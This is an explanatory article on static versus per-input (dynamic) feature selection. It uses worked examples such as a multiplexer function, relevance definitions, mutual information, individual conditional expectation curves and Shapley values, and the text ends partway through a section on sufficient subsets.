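# Static and dynamic feature selection: can a feature's relevance depend on the input?

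## What makes feature selection static or dynamic?

Feature selection is the practice of choosing, from all the variables that describe a case, the ones a predictive model will use. Each such variable is a *feature*: a column in a table of patients, a word in a film review, a pixel in a photograph. An *input*, written x, is one case with all its features filled in. A *model* is a function that takes an input and returns a *prediction*, and the *label* is the correct answer for that input. (Neural networks also compute *internal features*, patterns of activity inside the network. The plain word "feature" always means an input variable.)

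Most feature selection is *static*, which some authors call global. A modeller uses the whole training set to choose which features to keep, perhaps 40 of 5,000 columns, and discards the rest for every input. *Dynamic selection*, also known as local or instance-wise selection, chooses features separately for each input, so a word that was irrelevant to classifying one film review may determine how the next is classified.

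### One mask or many

For a model with d features, a *selection mask* is a list of d zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature kept. Static selection produces a single mask S for all inputs, while dynamic selection produces a function S(x) that returns a mask for each input x. Static selection is the special case in which this function is constant. SLDS LMU's *Instance-wise Feature Selection*, a set of university lecture slides, likewise describes dynamic selection as allowing two inputs to have different masks. If a trained model chooses the features, it is called the *selector*, and the model that predicts from the kept features is called the *predictor*.

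A very small function shows the difference. The *two-way multiplexer*, a standard part of digital circuits, has three features, c, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. It outputs x1 when c is 0 and x2 when c is 1:

f(c, x1, x2) = (1 − c)·x1 + c·x2

For the input c = 0, x1 = 1, x2 = 0, the output is 1. Changing x1 to 0 changes the output to 0, but changing x2 has no effect, so the function uses c and x1 when c is 0. If c is 1 and the other values stay the same, the output is 0. Changing x2 to 1 then changes the output to 1, but changing x1 has no effect, so the function uses c and x2. Written in the order (c, x1, x2), the mask is (1, 1, 0) when c is 0 and (1, 0, 1) when c is 1. This makes c a *control flow feature*, meaning that its value determines which of the other features the function uses.

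No static mask that keeps only two features allows perfect prediction. Suppose all eight combinations of values are equally likely. A predictor that sees only c and x1 is always right when c is 0 and must guess x2 when c is 1, so its accuracy is 75 percent. By symmetry, accuracy with c and x2 is also 75 percent. A predictor that sees only x1 and x2 is always right when they agree and must guess when they differ, which again gives 75 percent. Only the static mask (1, 1, 1) allows perfect prediction, but it is nearly useless as a description because it omits that either x1 or x2 is irrelevant on each input.

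The notation S(x) does not specify which features belong in the mask. If x1 and x2 are both 1, the output is 1 regardless of c, so one could argue that x1 and x2 account for the prediction without c, even though the function as written always reads c. The mask can therefore differ for the same input depending on whether it is defined as the features the function reads or the features that determine the output.

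### Three families of static selection

Static selection became a large field as datasets came to include many more features. In *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) give the example of gene expression data, where a study might have 6,000 to 60,000 features and fewer than 100 patients. With so many features and so few patients, some features will match the labels by chance, and a model that keeps them all can fit those chance matches. Using fewer features also reduces the computation a model needs and can help people understand the process behind the data. Guyon and Elisseeff sort the methods into filters, wrappers and embedded methods by how selection relates to model training.

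A *filter* picks features before the final model is trained, using a score that does not depend on that model. For example, a filter can rank every word in a set of emails by its mutual information with the label "spam" (how much knowing the word reduces uncertainty about the label) and keep the top thousand.

A *wrapper* treats the learning algorithm as a black box, trains it on different subsets of features, and compares how well the resulting models predict. Trying every subset is infeasible beyond a few dozen features, because d features have 2^d subsets, so wrappers usually search greedily. Forward selection starts with no features and adds the most helpful one at each step, while backward elimination starts with all of them and drops the least helpful. On a medical table, for example, backward elimination could remove one column at a time, retraining each time, until accuracy on held-out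 patients starts to fall. On the multiplexer, it starts at 100 percent accuracy, and removing any feature lowers accuracy by 25 points, so it stops and keeps all three features.

An *embedded* method selects features during training. One example is fitting a linear model with an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the error that training minimises. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, which removes those features from the model. Guyon and Elisseeff point out that decision trees are also embedded methods, since growing a tree means choosing which features to split on.

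A static mask may not match the set of relevant features, even when relevance is the same for every input. Kohavi and John (1997) distinguish finding the relevant features from finding the features that give the best accuracy, and show examples where the two goals lead to different subsets. For instance, if a table records body temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, a good subset will contain one column and omit the other because it is redundant, not because it is irrelevant.

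### The same families, one input at a time

In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) noticed that methods for explaining neural network predictions fall into the same three families. They pair each kind of static selection with methods that pick features for one input. The notes in brackets are not from the paper.

| Family | Static selection | Dynamic selection |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Forward selection; backward elimination | Input reduction (strip words away step by step); leave-one-out (erase a word and run the model again); LIME (fit a simple model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of the input) |
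| Filter | Pointwise mutual information (how far a feature and a label co-occur beyond chance); recursive feature elimination (repeatedly drop the features with the smallest weights) | Input gradient (how steeply the output changes with each feature); layerwise relevance propagation (pass the output score back through the network to the features); the k words with the most softmax attention |
| Embedded | ℓ1 penalty; elastic net (an ℓ1 penalty combined with a squared one) | Stochastic attention (the network samples which words to keep); sparse attention (the network gives some words a weight of exactly zero) |

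The parallel is closest in the embedded row. Attention is a component of a neural network that assigns each word a weight before the network combines them. The usual version, softmax, gives every word some weight, so selecting words requires a separate cutoff afterwards. Treviso and Martins therefore count "the k words with the most attention" as a filter. Sparse attention produces exact zeros while the network is running, much as an ℓ1 penalty produces them during training. The ℓ1 zeros then apply to every input, whereas sparse attention computes new ones for each input.

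In a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to a feature is that feature's weight, which is the same for every input. A filter that ranks features by gradient therefore returns the same mask each time, even if it is applied to each input separately. The ranking can change between inputs only if the model is nonlinear, because its gradients then vary with the input. This partly explains why research that developed around linear models could use one mask for all inputs.

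Wrappers are the loosest match between static and per-input methods, and Treviso and Martins say only that the per-input methods are "somewhat reminiscent" of the static ones. A static wrapper trains a new model for each subset of features. Leave-one-out and LIME run an existing model on altered inputs without retraining it. A static wrapper therefore measures how well one *could* predict without a feature, whereas leave-one-out measures how a particular model's output changes when the feature is removed. These measurements can differ greatly when two features carry the same information, because a retrained model can rely on the remaining feature and a fixed model may not. Sources also draw the boundaries between families differently. Treviso and Martins classify recursive feature elimination as a filter, while Guyon and Elisseeff discuss it among the embedded methods.

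The two columns differ in purpose, which matters more than the exact filing. Treviso and Martins associate *model interpretability* with static selection, where the aim is to understand how a model behaves overall, and features that fail the test are removed permanently. They associate *prediction explainability* with dynamic selection, where the aim is to explain why the model gave this output for this input, and a feature that is irrelevant now may be relevant for the next input. For the multiplexer, a statement about the whole model would be "it uses all three features, and c chooses between the other two". An explanation of the output for c = 0, x1 = 1, x2 = 0 would be "c was 0 and x1 was 1".

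A static mask also guarantees that no prediction depends on a deleted column. A mask computed after the prediction doesn't guarantee this, because the model received the whole input, and a word left out of S(x) may still have affected the result. Some systems avoid this problem by giving the predictor only the kept features, which the SLDS LMU slides describe as explaining first and predicting second.

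### Where the idea came from

Interest in relevance that varies from case to case is older than deep learning. In *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*, Turney formally separated primary, contextual and irrelevant features, a classification that accommodates inputs like the multiplexer's switch. Ordinary decision trees already used different features for different inputs. A tree for the multiplexer tests c at the root, then x1 on one branch and x2 on the other, so the tree uses all three features but each input passes through only two tests.

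Lazy decision trees, introduced in 1996, choose tests for each case as it arrives. The algorithm builds only the path needed to classify that case, so the tests can suit its feature values. A standard tree instead uses tests that work well on average over the training data.

Domingos (1997), in *A Unified Approach to Concept Learning*, applied the idea to instance-based learners, which classify a new case by comparing it with stored examples. Irrelevant features hurt these learners badly because each one adds noise to the comparison. For each stored example, his algorithm, RC, found the nearest neighbour with the same label and deleted, from that example alone, the features on which the two differed. It kept the deletion only if accuracy on the training set improved. Different stored examples therefore ended up with different features.

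Domingos compared RC with static forward and backward selection on 24 public datasets, using 20 random splits of each. RC was more accurate than forward selection on 20 datasets and more accurate than backward selection on 20. The average gains were modest, about 3 percentage points over forward selection and 2 over backward. They tended to be larger where RC chose more varied sets of features (correlations of 0.36 and 0.44). This is some evidence that the variation caused the gains, but he measured variation from RC's own choices, and the true dependence on context was unknown.

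In one of its losses, on a dataset of 90 post-operative patients, RC was about 61 percent accurate, compared with 68 percent for both static methods. Always predicting the most common outcome did better than all three. Nearly every feature was irrelevant for every patient. A static method tests removing a feature from all examples at once, which changes accuracy enough to distinguish the effect from noise. RC tests removing it from one example at a time, which produces a much smaller change. Choosing features for each input therefore requires more data, and it has no benefit when relevance doesn't vary between inputs.

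Pereira, Plastino and colleagues (2010), in *Lazy Attribute Selection*, used a simpler rule that postpones the choice until classification time. They illustrate it with a toy table of twelve rows, two features X and Y, and labels A and B. Entropy measures how mixed the labels are, and is 0 when they are all the same. Knowing X leaves an average of 0.23 bits of entropy and knowing Y leaves 0.69, so a static filter limited to one feature keeps X. But all three rows with Y = 4 have label B, while the rows with X = 4 are mixed. Their rule scores each feature by the entropy among rows that share the new case's value, or by the feature's average entropy if that is lower. For a case with X = 4 and Y = 4, X scores 0.23 and Y scores 0, so the rule picks Y.

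Across 40 public datasets, the lazy rule outperformed its static counterpart more often than not, but the result again depended on the data. With a three-nearest-neighbour classifier and three of thirteen features, the lazy rule scored 100 percent on a wine dataset, compared with 94.4 percent for the static rule. With the same settings on a Hungarian heart disease dataset, the static rule scored 84 percent and the lazy rule 83 percent.

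All of this work chose features to improve prediction. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, instead wanted to explain why a trained classifier gave a particular label, whether or not it was correct. By their account, Suermondt had earlier, in 1992, measured how much a diagnosis from a probabilistic network shifted when one piece of evidence was left out, and in 2008 others had explained single predictions by omitting features. Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient of the predicted probability at each input, and tested this method on a model that used 142 counts of chemical substructures to predict whether a compound causes mutations.

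Their best example concerns epoxides, substructures that generally make a molecule mutagenic. For nearly all the non-steroid compounds containing an epoxide, the gradient was positive, meaning that more epoxide raised the predicted risk. For nearly all the steroids containing one, it was just below zero. Chemists already knew that epoxides don't have this effect in steroids, so the model had learned a real exception. A single importance score for "epoxide" would have hidden it by averaging over both groups.

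### Two uses of one name

"Dynamic feature selection" now has two meanings, and it is not always clear which one a paper uses. In the sense that Treviso and Martins use, the whole input is available from the start, and the mask marks the features that mattered for the prediction. In the other sense, called *sequential acquisition*, the features are unknown at the start, and obtaining them takes money or other resources. For example, a doctor who has a temperature reading must decide whether to order a blood test or a scan using only the results already in hand. On the multiplexer, a sensible strategy is to obtain c first and then, depending on its value, either x1 or x2. An explainer would list the same two features for that input, but it would have access to all three from the start.

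## How can a feature that looks irrelevant overall decide a single prediction?

Static selection deletes a feature when its score over the whole dataset is low. That feature could still have decided a particular prediction, depending on what the score measured. One kind of zero score nearly rules this out, but most of the low scores that lead people to delete features do not.

### Strong and weak relevance

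*Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) defines two degrees of relevance, and much of the later literature builds on these definitions. Let x_i be the value of feature i, r the values of all the other features, and y a label. Then p(y | x_i, r) is the probability of the label given every feature, and p(y | r) is its probability given every feature except i.

- Feature i is *strongly relevant* if p(y | x_i, r) differs from p(y | r) for at least one label and at least one input that occurs with non-zero probability.
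- It is *weakly relevant* if it is not strongly relevant, but the same kind of difference appears when r covers only some of the remaining features.
- It is *irrelevant* if it is neither.

Roughly, a feature is strongly relevant if the best possible classifier gets worse without it, and weakly relevant if it can help but has a substitute. The formal definition of strong relevance is slightly looser and includes some features whose removal doesn't reduce accuracy. Suppose a case has a 75 percent chance of label 1 without feature i, and learning the feature's value moves the chance to either 60 or 90 percent. The feature is strongly relevant, but the best guess is label 1 either way, so accuracy stays the same without it.

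Kohavi and John defined two degrees of relevance, strong and weak, because earlier definitions disagreed about a simple example with five yes/no features. The label is 1 when exactly one of X1 and X2 is 1 (the XOR function), X4 is always the opposite of X2, and X5 is always the opposite of X3. A classifier needs X1 and either X2 or X4, but X3 and X5 are useless. One earlier definition required a feature to shift the label's probability by itself, so no feature counted as relevant. Another also included a feature's connection to other features, so all five counted as relevant, even X3 and X5. Under two others, only X1 was relevant. Under Kohavi and John's definitions, X1 is strongly relevant, X2 and X4 are weakly relevant, and X3 and X5 are irrelevant.

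A feature needs to change the probabilities for only one input to be strongly or weakly relevant. A blood test that changes them for one patient in a million is strongly relevant. A feature is irrelevant only if it never changes them for anyone, whichever other features the classifier has. A feature that is irrelevant in this strict sense cannot decide a single prediction if the classifier uses the true probabilities.

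### When the average is exactly zero

Information theory gives the same result in terms of an average. For one input x, compare the label's probabilities with and without feature i using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · log2 [ p(y | x) / p(y | r) ]

This number, measured in bits, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. If two labels are equally likely without the feature and one of them is certain with it, D(x) is log2(1/0.5), or 1 bit. Prediction difference analysis makes a similar comparison to explain how a model classified one image. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) develops this method further.

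The *conditional mutual information* of feature i and the label, given all the other features, is the average number of bits that feature i adds once the others are known. Its definition is

I = Σ_x Σ_y p(x, y) · log2 [ p(y | x) / p(y | r) ]

Since p(x, y) equals p(x) · p(y | x), collecting the terms that belong to each input gives

I = Σ_x p(x) · D(x)

The overall score is therefore the average of the per-input divergences. Some scores computed from a trained model have the same form. One method replaces a feature's value with a random draw and measures how much the model's loss rises. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) shows that, for an optimal model and cross-entropy loss, this rise equals the average divergence between p(y | x) and the prediction made with the replaced value.

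D(x) is never negative, so its average is zero only if D(x) is zero for every input that can occur. (With continuous features, there may be exceptions with a total probability of zero.) A feature is strongly relevant exactly when its conditional mutual information is above zero, as *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) also notes. A feature with a score of exactly zero therefore matters for almost no input once the other features are available.

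A small positive average is much less restrictive than an average of zero. If the average is 0.01 bit, at most 1 percent of inputs can have a divergence of 1 bit or more, but the predictions for those inputs may depend entirely on the feature. "Irrelevant overall" must therefore mean something weaker than a score of zero on this measure. The feature may matter so rarely that its average is small. The score used may measure the feature alone, or let positive and negative effects cancel. The model may also have a copy of the feature, or the feature may have just missed a cut-off.

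### Rare cases

The multiplexer described earlier outputs x1 when c is 0 and x2 when c is 1. Suppose x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other and of c, and c is 1 in only 1 percent of cases. The table shows how much information each feature adds when the other two are known, and how much accuracy is lost by deleting it.

| Feature | Average | When c = 0 | When c = 1 | Accuracy lost overall |
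|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.99 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 49.5 points |
| x2 | 0.01 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0.5 points |
| c | 0.04 bit | 0.014 bit if x1 and x2 differ, otherwise 0 | 6.64 bits if x1 and x2 differ, otherwise 0 | 0.5 points |

Deleting x2 lowers accuracy from 100 to 99.5 percent, which many modellers would accept in return for a smaller model. The whole loss falls on the cases where c is 1, where the predictor now does no better than chance and its accuracy drops from 100 to 50 percent.

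If x1 and x2 differ and c is unknown, the output equals x1 with 99 percent probability. Learning that c is 1 makes it certain that the output equals x2, which previously had a probability of only 1 percent. Feature c therefore provides log2(1/0.01), or about 6.64, bits.

Forward selection, which adds one feature at a time, leaves out even more. It starts with x1, which gives 99.5 percent accuracy by itself. Adding only c or only x2 leaves accuracy unchanged, because each improves the predictions only in combination with the other. A search that stops when no single addition helps will therefore keep x1 alone. The resulting model looks very good overall but is no better than a coin toss on 1 percent of cases.

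A feature that matters only in rare cases is even harder to detect in a real dataset. Among 1,000 training cases, only about ten would have c = 1, and only those cases provide evidence about whether x2 is relevant. Turney points out that random variation in a sample makes almost any feature appear to shift the label slightly, so a practical test has to ignore differences below some tolerance. A tolerance high enough to exclude noise may also exclude a feature like x2.

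### Features that need other features

Suppose all eight inputs of the multiplexer are equally likely. The output is then 1 in half of the cases with c = 0 and in half of the cases with c = 1, so c alone carries no information about the output, and a filter that scores features one at a time gives it a score of exactly zero. Yet c decides the output whenever x1 and x2 differ. Once x1 and x2 are known, c adds 1 bit of information on those inputs and none on the rest, for an average of 0.5 bit.

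This doesn't contradict the zero case, because the filter computes that zero without considering the other features. Turney calls a feature *primary* if it is useful in isolation and *contextual* if it is useful only in combination with other features. In recognising spoken vowels, the sound spectrum is primary and the speaker's accent is contextual, because the accent doesn't identify a vowel but affects how to interpret the sounds. Turney also counts how many other features a contextual feature needs. Feature c needs only one, since it adds about 0.31 bit given x1 alone.

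In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) use the XOR function as an extreme case of how much the two scores can differ. With two independent, equally likely inputs, neither is associated with the output on its own, but once one is known, the other always determines the output. A filter that scores features one at a time would therefore delete a feature that decides every prediction. Raskutti and colleagues prove that when features are independent, a feature that adds nothing given the others is also uninformative alone, but a feature that is uninformative alone may add a great deal given the others.

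In information decomposition, a positive conditional mutual information can come from information unique to the feature, information available only in combination with other features, or both, as *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) explains. The multiplexer's switch has no unique information, so its 0.5 bit comes entirely from the combination.

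Splitting the data by a suspected context, such as the sex of the patients, and scoring the features within each group doesn't always reveal that a feature's relevance depends on that context. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2016) constructed a counterexample in *Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests*. It has two yes/no features, X1 and X2, and a yes/no context. If X2 equals the context, the output equals X1. Otherwise the output is 2 or 3 at random. X1 carries 0.5 bit about the output both over the whole dataset and within each context group, so the context appears to make no difference. Only a split by both X2 and the context shows that X1 carries 1 bit when they match and nothing when they don't.

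Sutera and colleagues address this by growing a forest of random decision trees without the context variable. At each node that splits on a feature, they compare the feature's information about the output with and without fixing the context at a given value. They average the absolute differences so that increases at some nodes don't cancel decreases at others. With unlimited data and trees, this average is zero for every context value exactly when the feature's relevance doesn't depend on the context. This guarantee is strong, but the method requires someone to choose the context variable in advance.

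### Effects that cancel

Divergences are never negative, so they cannot cancel when averaged, but many common summaries average effects that can be positive or negative. For example, let g(x1, x2) = x1 · x2, where x2 is +1 or −1 equally often. Raising x1 by one unit raises the output by one when x2 = +1 and lowers it by one when x2 = −1. The average effect of x1 is therefore zero, even though x1 affects the output for every input.

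A *partial dependence plot* shows this kind of average. To draw one for x1, a program sets x1 to the same value in every row of the dataset, leaves the other columns unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. It then repeats this for other values of x1. For g, the average is ½·x1 − ½·x1 = 0 for every value of x1, so the plot is a flat line.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing one curve per row instead of averaging over the rows. They call these *individual conditional expectation* curves. The partial dependence plot is the mean of these curves. For g, the curves are straight lines, half with slope +1 and half with slope −1.

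They tested the idea on 1,000 simulated cases with the rule

Y = 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 + 10·X2·[X3 ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The three features vary evenly between −1 and 1. The slope for X2 is therefore −5 when X3 is negative and +5 otherwise. After training a gradient boosting model, which adds together many small decision trees, they found that its partial dependence plot suggested no meaningful link between X2 and the prediction. The individual curves rose or fell steeply, depending on X3.

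Goldstein and colleagues' example with real data is a random forest that predicts median house prices in Boston census tracts. The partial dependence plot for the age of the houses is nearly flat, with perhaps a slight fall. But the curves for individual tracts, when aligned at a common starting point, diverge by up to about 14 percent of the range of prices. Below an age of about 60 on the dataset's scale, age has almost no effect on the prediction for any tract. Above 60, it raises the prediction for some tracts and lowers it for others. The number of rooms appears to explain part of this split. The model associates age with higher prices where houses have more rooms than the median and with lower prices where they have fewer.

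Cancellation and dependence on other features can be the same effect measured by two scores. In the multiplexer with equally likely inputs, changing c from 0 to 1 raises the output for a quarter of the combinations of x1 and x2, lowers it for another quarter, and has no effect on the remaining half. The increases and decreases cancel on average, so the partial dependence of c is flat and c scores zero in a filter.

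When features are correlated, an individual curve may include inputs that never occur, such as a person two metres tall who weighs 40 kilograms, because it changes one feature and holds the rest fixed. The model's behaviour on such inputs reveals little about real cases. *RHALE* (2023), which concerns another kind of effect plot, notes that individual curves and partial dependence share this limitation. It also notes that single-number measures of interaction show how strongly two features interact but not where in the data the interaction changes the effect.

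### Copies and cut-offs

Redundancy is the one case in which a feature can have an average divergence of exactly zero and still carry the information that a prediction depends on. In Turney's example, the simplest version, an exact copy of a strongly relevant feature is added to the dataset. Both features are then only weakly relevant, since each adds nothing to the other. The divergence is zero for every input, but only because the copy is present.

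Deleting every feature that isn't strongly relevant is therefore risky. As *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (2015) observes, this rule would delete both of two redundant features, and the information they share would be lost. A more careful method deletes one copy and then rechecks the other, which is now indispensable. Static selection doesn't reduce accuracy in this case, but the choice of which copy to keep may be arbitrary, and a reader who sees only the remaining feature may conclude that the deleted one was unrelated to the label.

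Exact copies are unusual, but ordinary data preparation produces a similar effect. Kohavi and John describe a colour with four possible values, which programs commonly store as four yes/no columns. Any three columns determine the fourth, so each column would be irrelevant under most definitions of relevance, even if colour decides the label.

A limit on the number of features can exclude one that has no copy and a reasonable score. In a larger multiplexer, for example, a switch chooses, with equal probability, which of 100 independent yes/no features becomes the output. Each feature adds 0.01 bit on average, but a full bit when the switch chooses it. If a model can use only the switch and 50 other features, the remaining 50 must be dropped, although nothing distinguishes them from those that stay. In a finite sample, noise would decide the ranking. Although each dropped feature adds little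 on average, together they determine half of all outputs, and accuracy falls to 75 percent without them.

### Important overall, idle for one input

Conversely, a feature that looks important overall can be irrelevant to a single prediction, because a high average requires large effects on only some inputs. In the multiplexer with c = 1 in 1 percent of cases, x1 comes first in every ranking, and deleting it nearly halves accuracy. But x1 has no effect when c = 1.

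In probability theory, this pattern is called *context-specific independence*, which Sutera and colleagues trace to work by Boutilier and others in 1996. Two variables that are dependent in general may become independent once a third takes a particular value. Here, the output is independent of x1 given c = 1, but not given c = 0.

The epoxide feature that Baehrens and colleagues examined comes close to this pattern, since it had almost no effect on the model's predictions for steroids. A chemist who relied on the feature's general effect to explain a prediction about a steroid would give the wrong reason.

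### Evidence from medical models

Constructed functions prove that a feature can be negligible on average and decisive in one case, but not that trained models behave this way on real data. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) provide good evidence that they do in *Explainable AI for Trees*, using a large health survey of the United States population. They trained gradient-boosted trees on 79 features of 14,407 people, 4,785 of whom had died by 1992, to predict the risk of death over about twenty years.

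They then computed a Shapley value for each feature and each person, which measures how much the feature contributed to that person's prediction. They used these values to draw a bar chart of each feature's average effect size and, beside it, a plot with one dot for every person.

Many of the medical tests had short bars but long tails of dots. The test result made little difference to the prediction for most people, but greatly raised the predicted risk for a few. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that features of low global importance can be "extremely important for specific individuals". The natural explanation for the short bars is that large effects are rare, as with x2 in the multiplexer. Cancellation cannot explain them, because the bars average the size of each effect regardless of direction. The long tails always pointed towards higher risk, which Lundberg and colleagues take to mean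 that there are many abnormal ways to die early but few to live longer.

The same feature value could also have different effects. Among people in the survey with a systolic blood pressure of 180, the model raised the predicted risk more for those who had high blood pressure early in life than for those who had it late. In a second model, which predicted kidney failure, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen was also high.

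This is convincing evidence about the model but weaker evidence about medicine, because a large Shapley value means that the model's output depends heavily on a test result, not that the underlying condition causes early death. The plot also makes it easier to see that unusual patients exist than to count them.

Two more recent clinical models fit the pattern, although the evidence from each is thin. *Development of a machine learning-based mortality prediction model* describes a neural network that predicts mortality in patients with both a mental disorder and COVID-19. The liver enzyme AST had relatively little influence overall, but it was one of the two features that did most to lower one patient's predicted risk. The features had already passed through a static ℓ1 selection before the network was trained. That selection may have removed features that mattered only for a handful of patients,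 and no later explanation of the network could reveal them.

*Interpretable predictive model for deterioration of kidney function* reports which features most influenced predictions for patients with combined heart, kidney and metabolic disease. The top three overall were a blood marker of heart strain, the protein albumin, and the fraction of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Protein in the urine ranked lower, but it was among the features that substantially shifted the prediction for one representative patient. A modeller limited to the top three features would have removed it. Each example concerns a single patient, so we can't tell from either how common such cases are.

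### What the data require and what the model uses

So far, "relevant" has sometimes referred to the data and sometimes to a trained model, and a feature can be relevant in one sense but not the other. Conditional mutual information is a property of the data that measures what a feature adds for the best possible predictor. Raskutti and colleagues contrast this with relevance to a prediction function. A feature is globally irrelevant to a function if changing that feature alone never changes the output, and locally irrelevant if small changes to it make no difference near a particular input. Neither definition depends on the true label or on how often an input occurs.

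One example has two identical features, X1 and X2, and a label equal to both, so only one is needed to predict the label. A model that predicts ½·X1 + ½·X2 is always right on such data, but it uses both. If X2 is 0, changing X1 from 0 to 2 changes the prediction from 0 to 1. An input with X1 at 2 and X2 at 0 can never occur in the data, but it could occur after deployment if the features came from two sensors that had always agreed and one broke. This model therefore depends on X1, even though X1 is dispensable for predicting the label in the original data.

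Raskutti and colleagues prove that the two kinds of global relevance agree under fairly strict conditions. The label must be an exact, noise-free function of the features, and relevance must be measured with respect to that same function. No feature may be fully determined by the others, and continuous features must meet some technical conditions. The two kinds also agree in a simple discrete case, the multiplexer with all eight inputs possible. But most trained models only approximate the process that produced their data, and most datasets contain overlapping features.

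A model may use features that are irrelevant even in the strictest sense. Kohavi and John trained C4.5, a standard decision tree program, on an artificial problem with three relevant and three irrelevant features. Five of the resulting tree's 15 tests used irrelevant features, and its error rate was 24.3 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for a tree trained on only the relevant features. An accurate explanation of the first tree would have to include the irrelevant features because the tree tests them, even though they have no bearing on the problem itself.

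Lundberg and colleagues ran a simulation based on their survey data in which the outcome depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship less linear, a linear model began to give weight to other features. This could happen even when it was as accurate as the boosted trees, so good accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the features that produced the outcome.

A limited model sometimes needs a feature that adds no information. Raskutti and colleagues show this with a label equal to X1² and a second feature, X2, that also equals X1². X2 is redundant given X1, but a linear model needs it because it cannot compute the square from X1. Kohavi and John use a column that always contains 1. The column carries no information, but a linear classifier with its threshold fixed at zero may need it to get the effect of a nonzero threshold.

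A feature can also be relevant overall but have no effect on a model's prediction. Kohavi and John consider a label that is 1 when X3 is 1 or when X1 and X2 are both 1, with all eight inputs equally likely. All three features are strongly relevant. But if the model can only test whether a fixed list of conditions all hold, the most accurate model tests X3 alone and is right 87.5 percent of the time. On the input X1 = 1, X2 = 1, X3 = 0, it wrongly predicts 0 because it ignores X1 and X2, which together make the correct label 1.

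## What does it mean for a feature to matter for one input?

Researchers use at least four definitions of what it means for a feature to matter for one input, and these can give different answers for the same function and input. Below, f is a trained model, x is the input whose prediction needs explaining, and "matter" means matter to the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The test case is the multiplexer, with c, x1 and x2 independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

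### Gradients

The gradient measures how steeply the output changes when one feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed:

G_i(x) = ∂f/∂x_i, evaluated at x

Baehrens and colleagues call the full list of these slopes, computed on a predicted probability, an *explanation vector*. In one of their examples, a classifier uses four measurements of each flower to separate one species of iris, versicolor, from two others, setosa and virginica, which share a label. The explanation vectors for setosa and virginica point in opposite directions, because setosa petals are smaller than versicolor petals and virginica petals are larger.

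The iris classifier returns only a label, so its output is constant except where it jumps from one label to another. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't show which features matter. Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth approximation to the classifier and used the approximation's gradient instead, so the quality of their explanations depends on how closely the approximation matches the classifier.

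For the multiplexer, the formula (1 − c)·x1 + c·x2 has slope x2 − x1 for c, slope 1 − c for x1 and slope c for x2. At c = 0, x1 = 1, x2 = 0, the slopes are −1, 1 and 0. But replacing c with c² leaves all eight outputs unchanged and makes the slope for c zero at this input. With yes/no features, the gradient depends on how the formula behaves between 0 and 1, where there are no actual inputs.

### Flipping and removal

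A more direct method changes the feature's value and compares the two outputs:

Δ_i(x) = f(x) − f(x with feature i changed)

A yes/no feature has only one other value, so changing it means flipping it. At c = 0, x1 = 1, x2 = 0, flipping c or x1 changes the output, but flipping x2 doesn't. For features with more than two possible values, the explainer must pick a replacement value or average over many random ones, which amounts to removing the feature.

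Changing one feature at a time can miss features that affect the output only when changed together. At c = 0, x1 = 1, x2 = 1, flipping c has no effect because x2 is also 1, and flipping x2 has no effect because c is 0. Flipping both changes the output from 1 to 0. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) therefore look for *contrastive explanations*, which are minimal groups of features whose joint change can alter the prediction. This input has two, {x1} and {c, x2}.

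### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply them to a model, an explainer treats the features as the team and needs a value v(S) for knowing only the features in a set S. The usual choice is the expected output when those features have their values from x and the rest are random:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The distribution that supplies the random values is the *background distribution*. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in v when feature i joins the known features, taken over every order in which the d features could become known:

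φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum is over all sets S that do not contain i. The values of all the features add up to f(x) − v(∅), the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

For the multiplexer at c = 0, x1 = 1, x2 = 0, with all eight inputs equally likely in the background, the expected outputs are:

| Known features | Expected output |
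|---|---|
| none | 1/2 |
| c | 1/2 |
| x1 | 3/4 |
| x2 | 1/4 |
| c and x1 | 1 |
| c and x2 | 1/2 |
| x1 and x2 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 |

For example, if only x1 = 1 is known, the output is certainly 1 when c is 0 and has an even chance of being 1 when c is 1, which averages to 3/4. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for joining first, 1/6 for joining after each particular single feature, and 1/3 for joining last. This gives:

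φ_c = 1/3·(1/2 − 1/2) + 1/6·(1 − 3/4) + 1/6·(1/2 − 1/4) + 1/3·(1 − 1/2) = 1/4

φ_x1 = 1/3·(3/4 − 1/2) + 1/6·(1 − 1/2) + 1/6·(1/2 − 1/4) + 1/3·(1 − 1/2) = 3/8

φ_x2 = 1/3·(1/4 − 1/2) + 1/6·(1/2 − 1/2) + 1/6·(1/2 − 3/4) + 1/3·(1 − 1) = −1/8

The three values add up to 1/2, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 1/2. Once c = 0 is known, x2 makes no difference, so its negative score comes entirely from orders in which x2 becomes known before c. In those orders, c might still be 1 when x2 is revealed, so learning that x2 is 0 lowers the expected output.

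### Sufficient subsets

A set of features S is a *sufficient subset* for x if their values guarantee the prediction:

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on all the features in S

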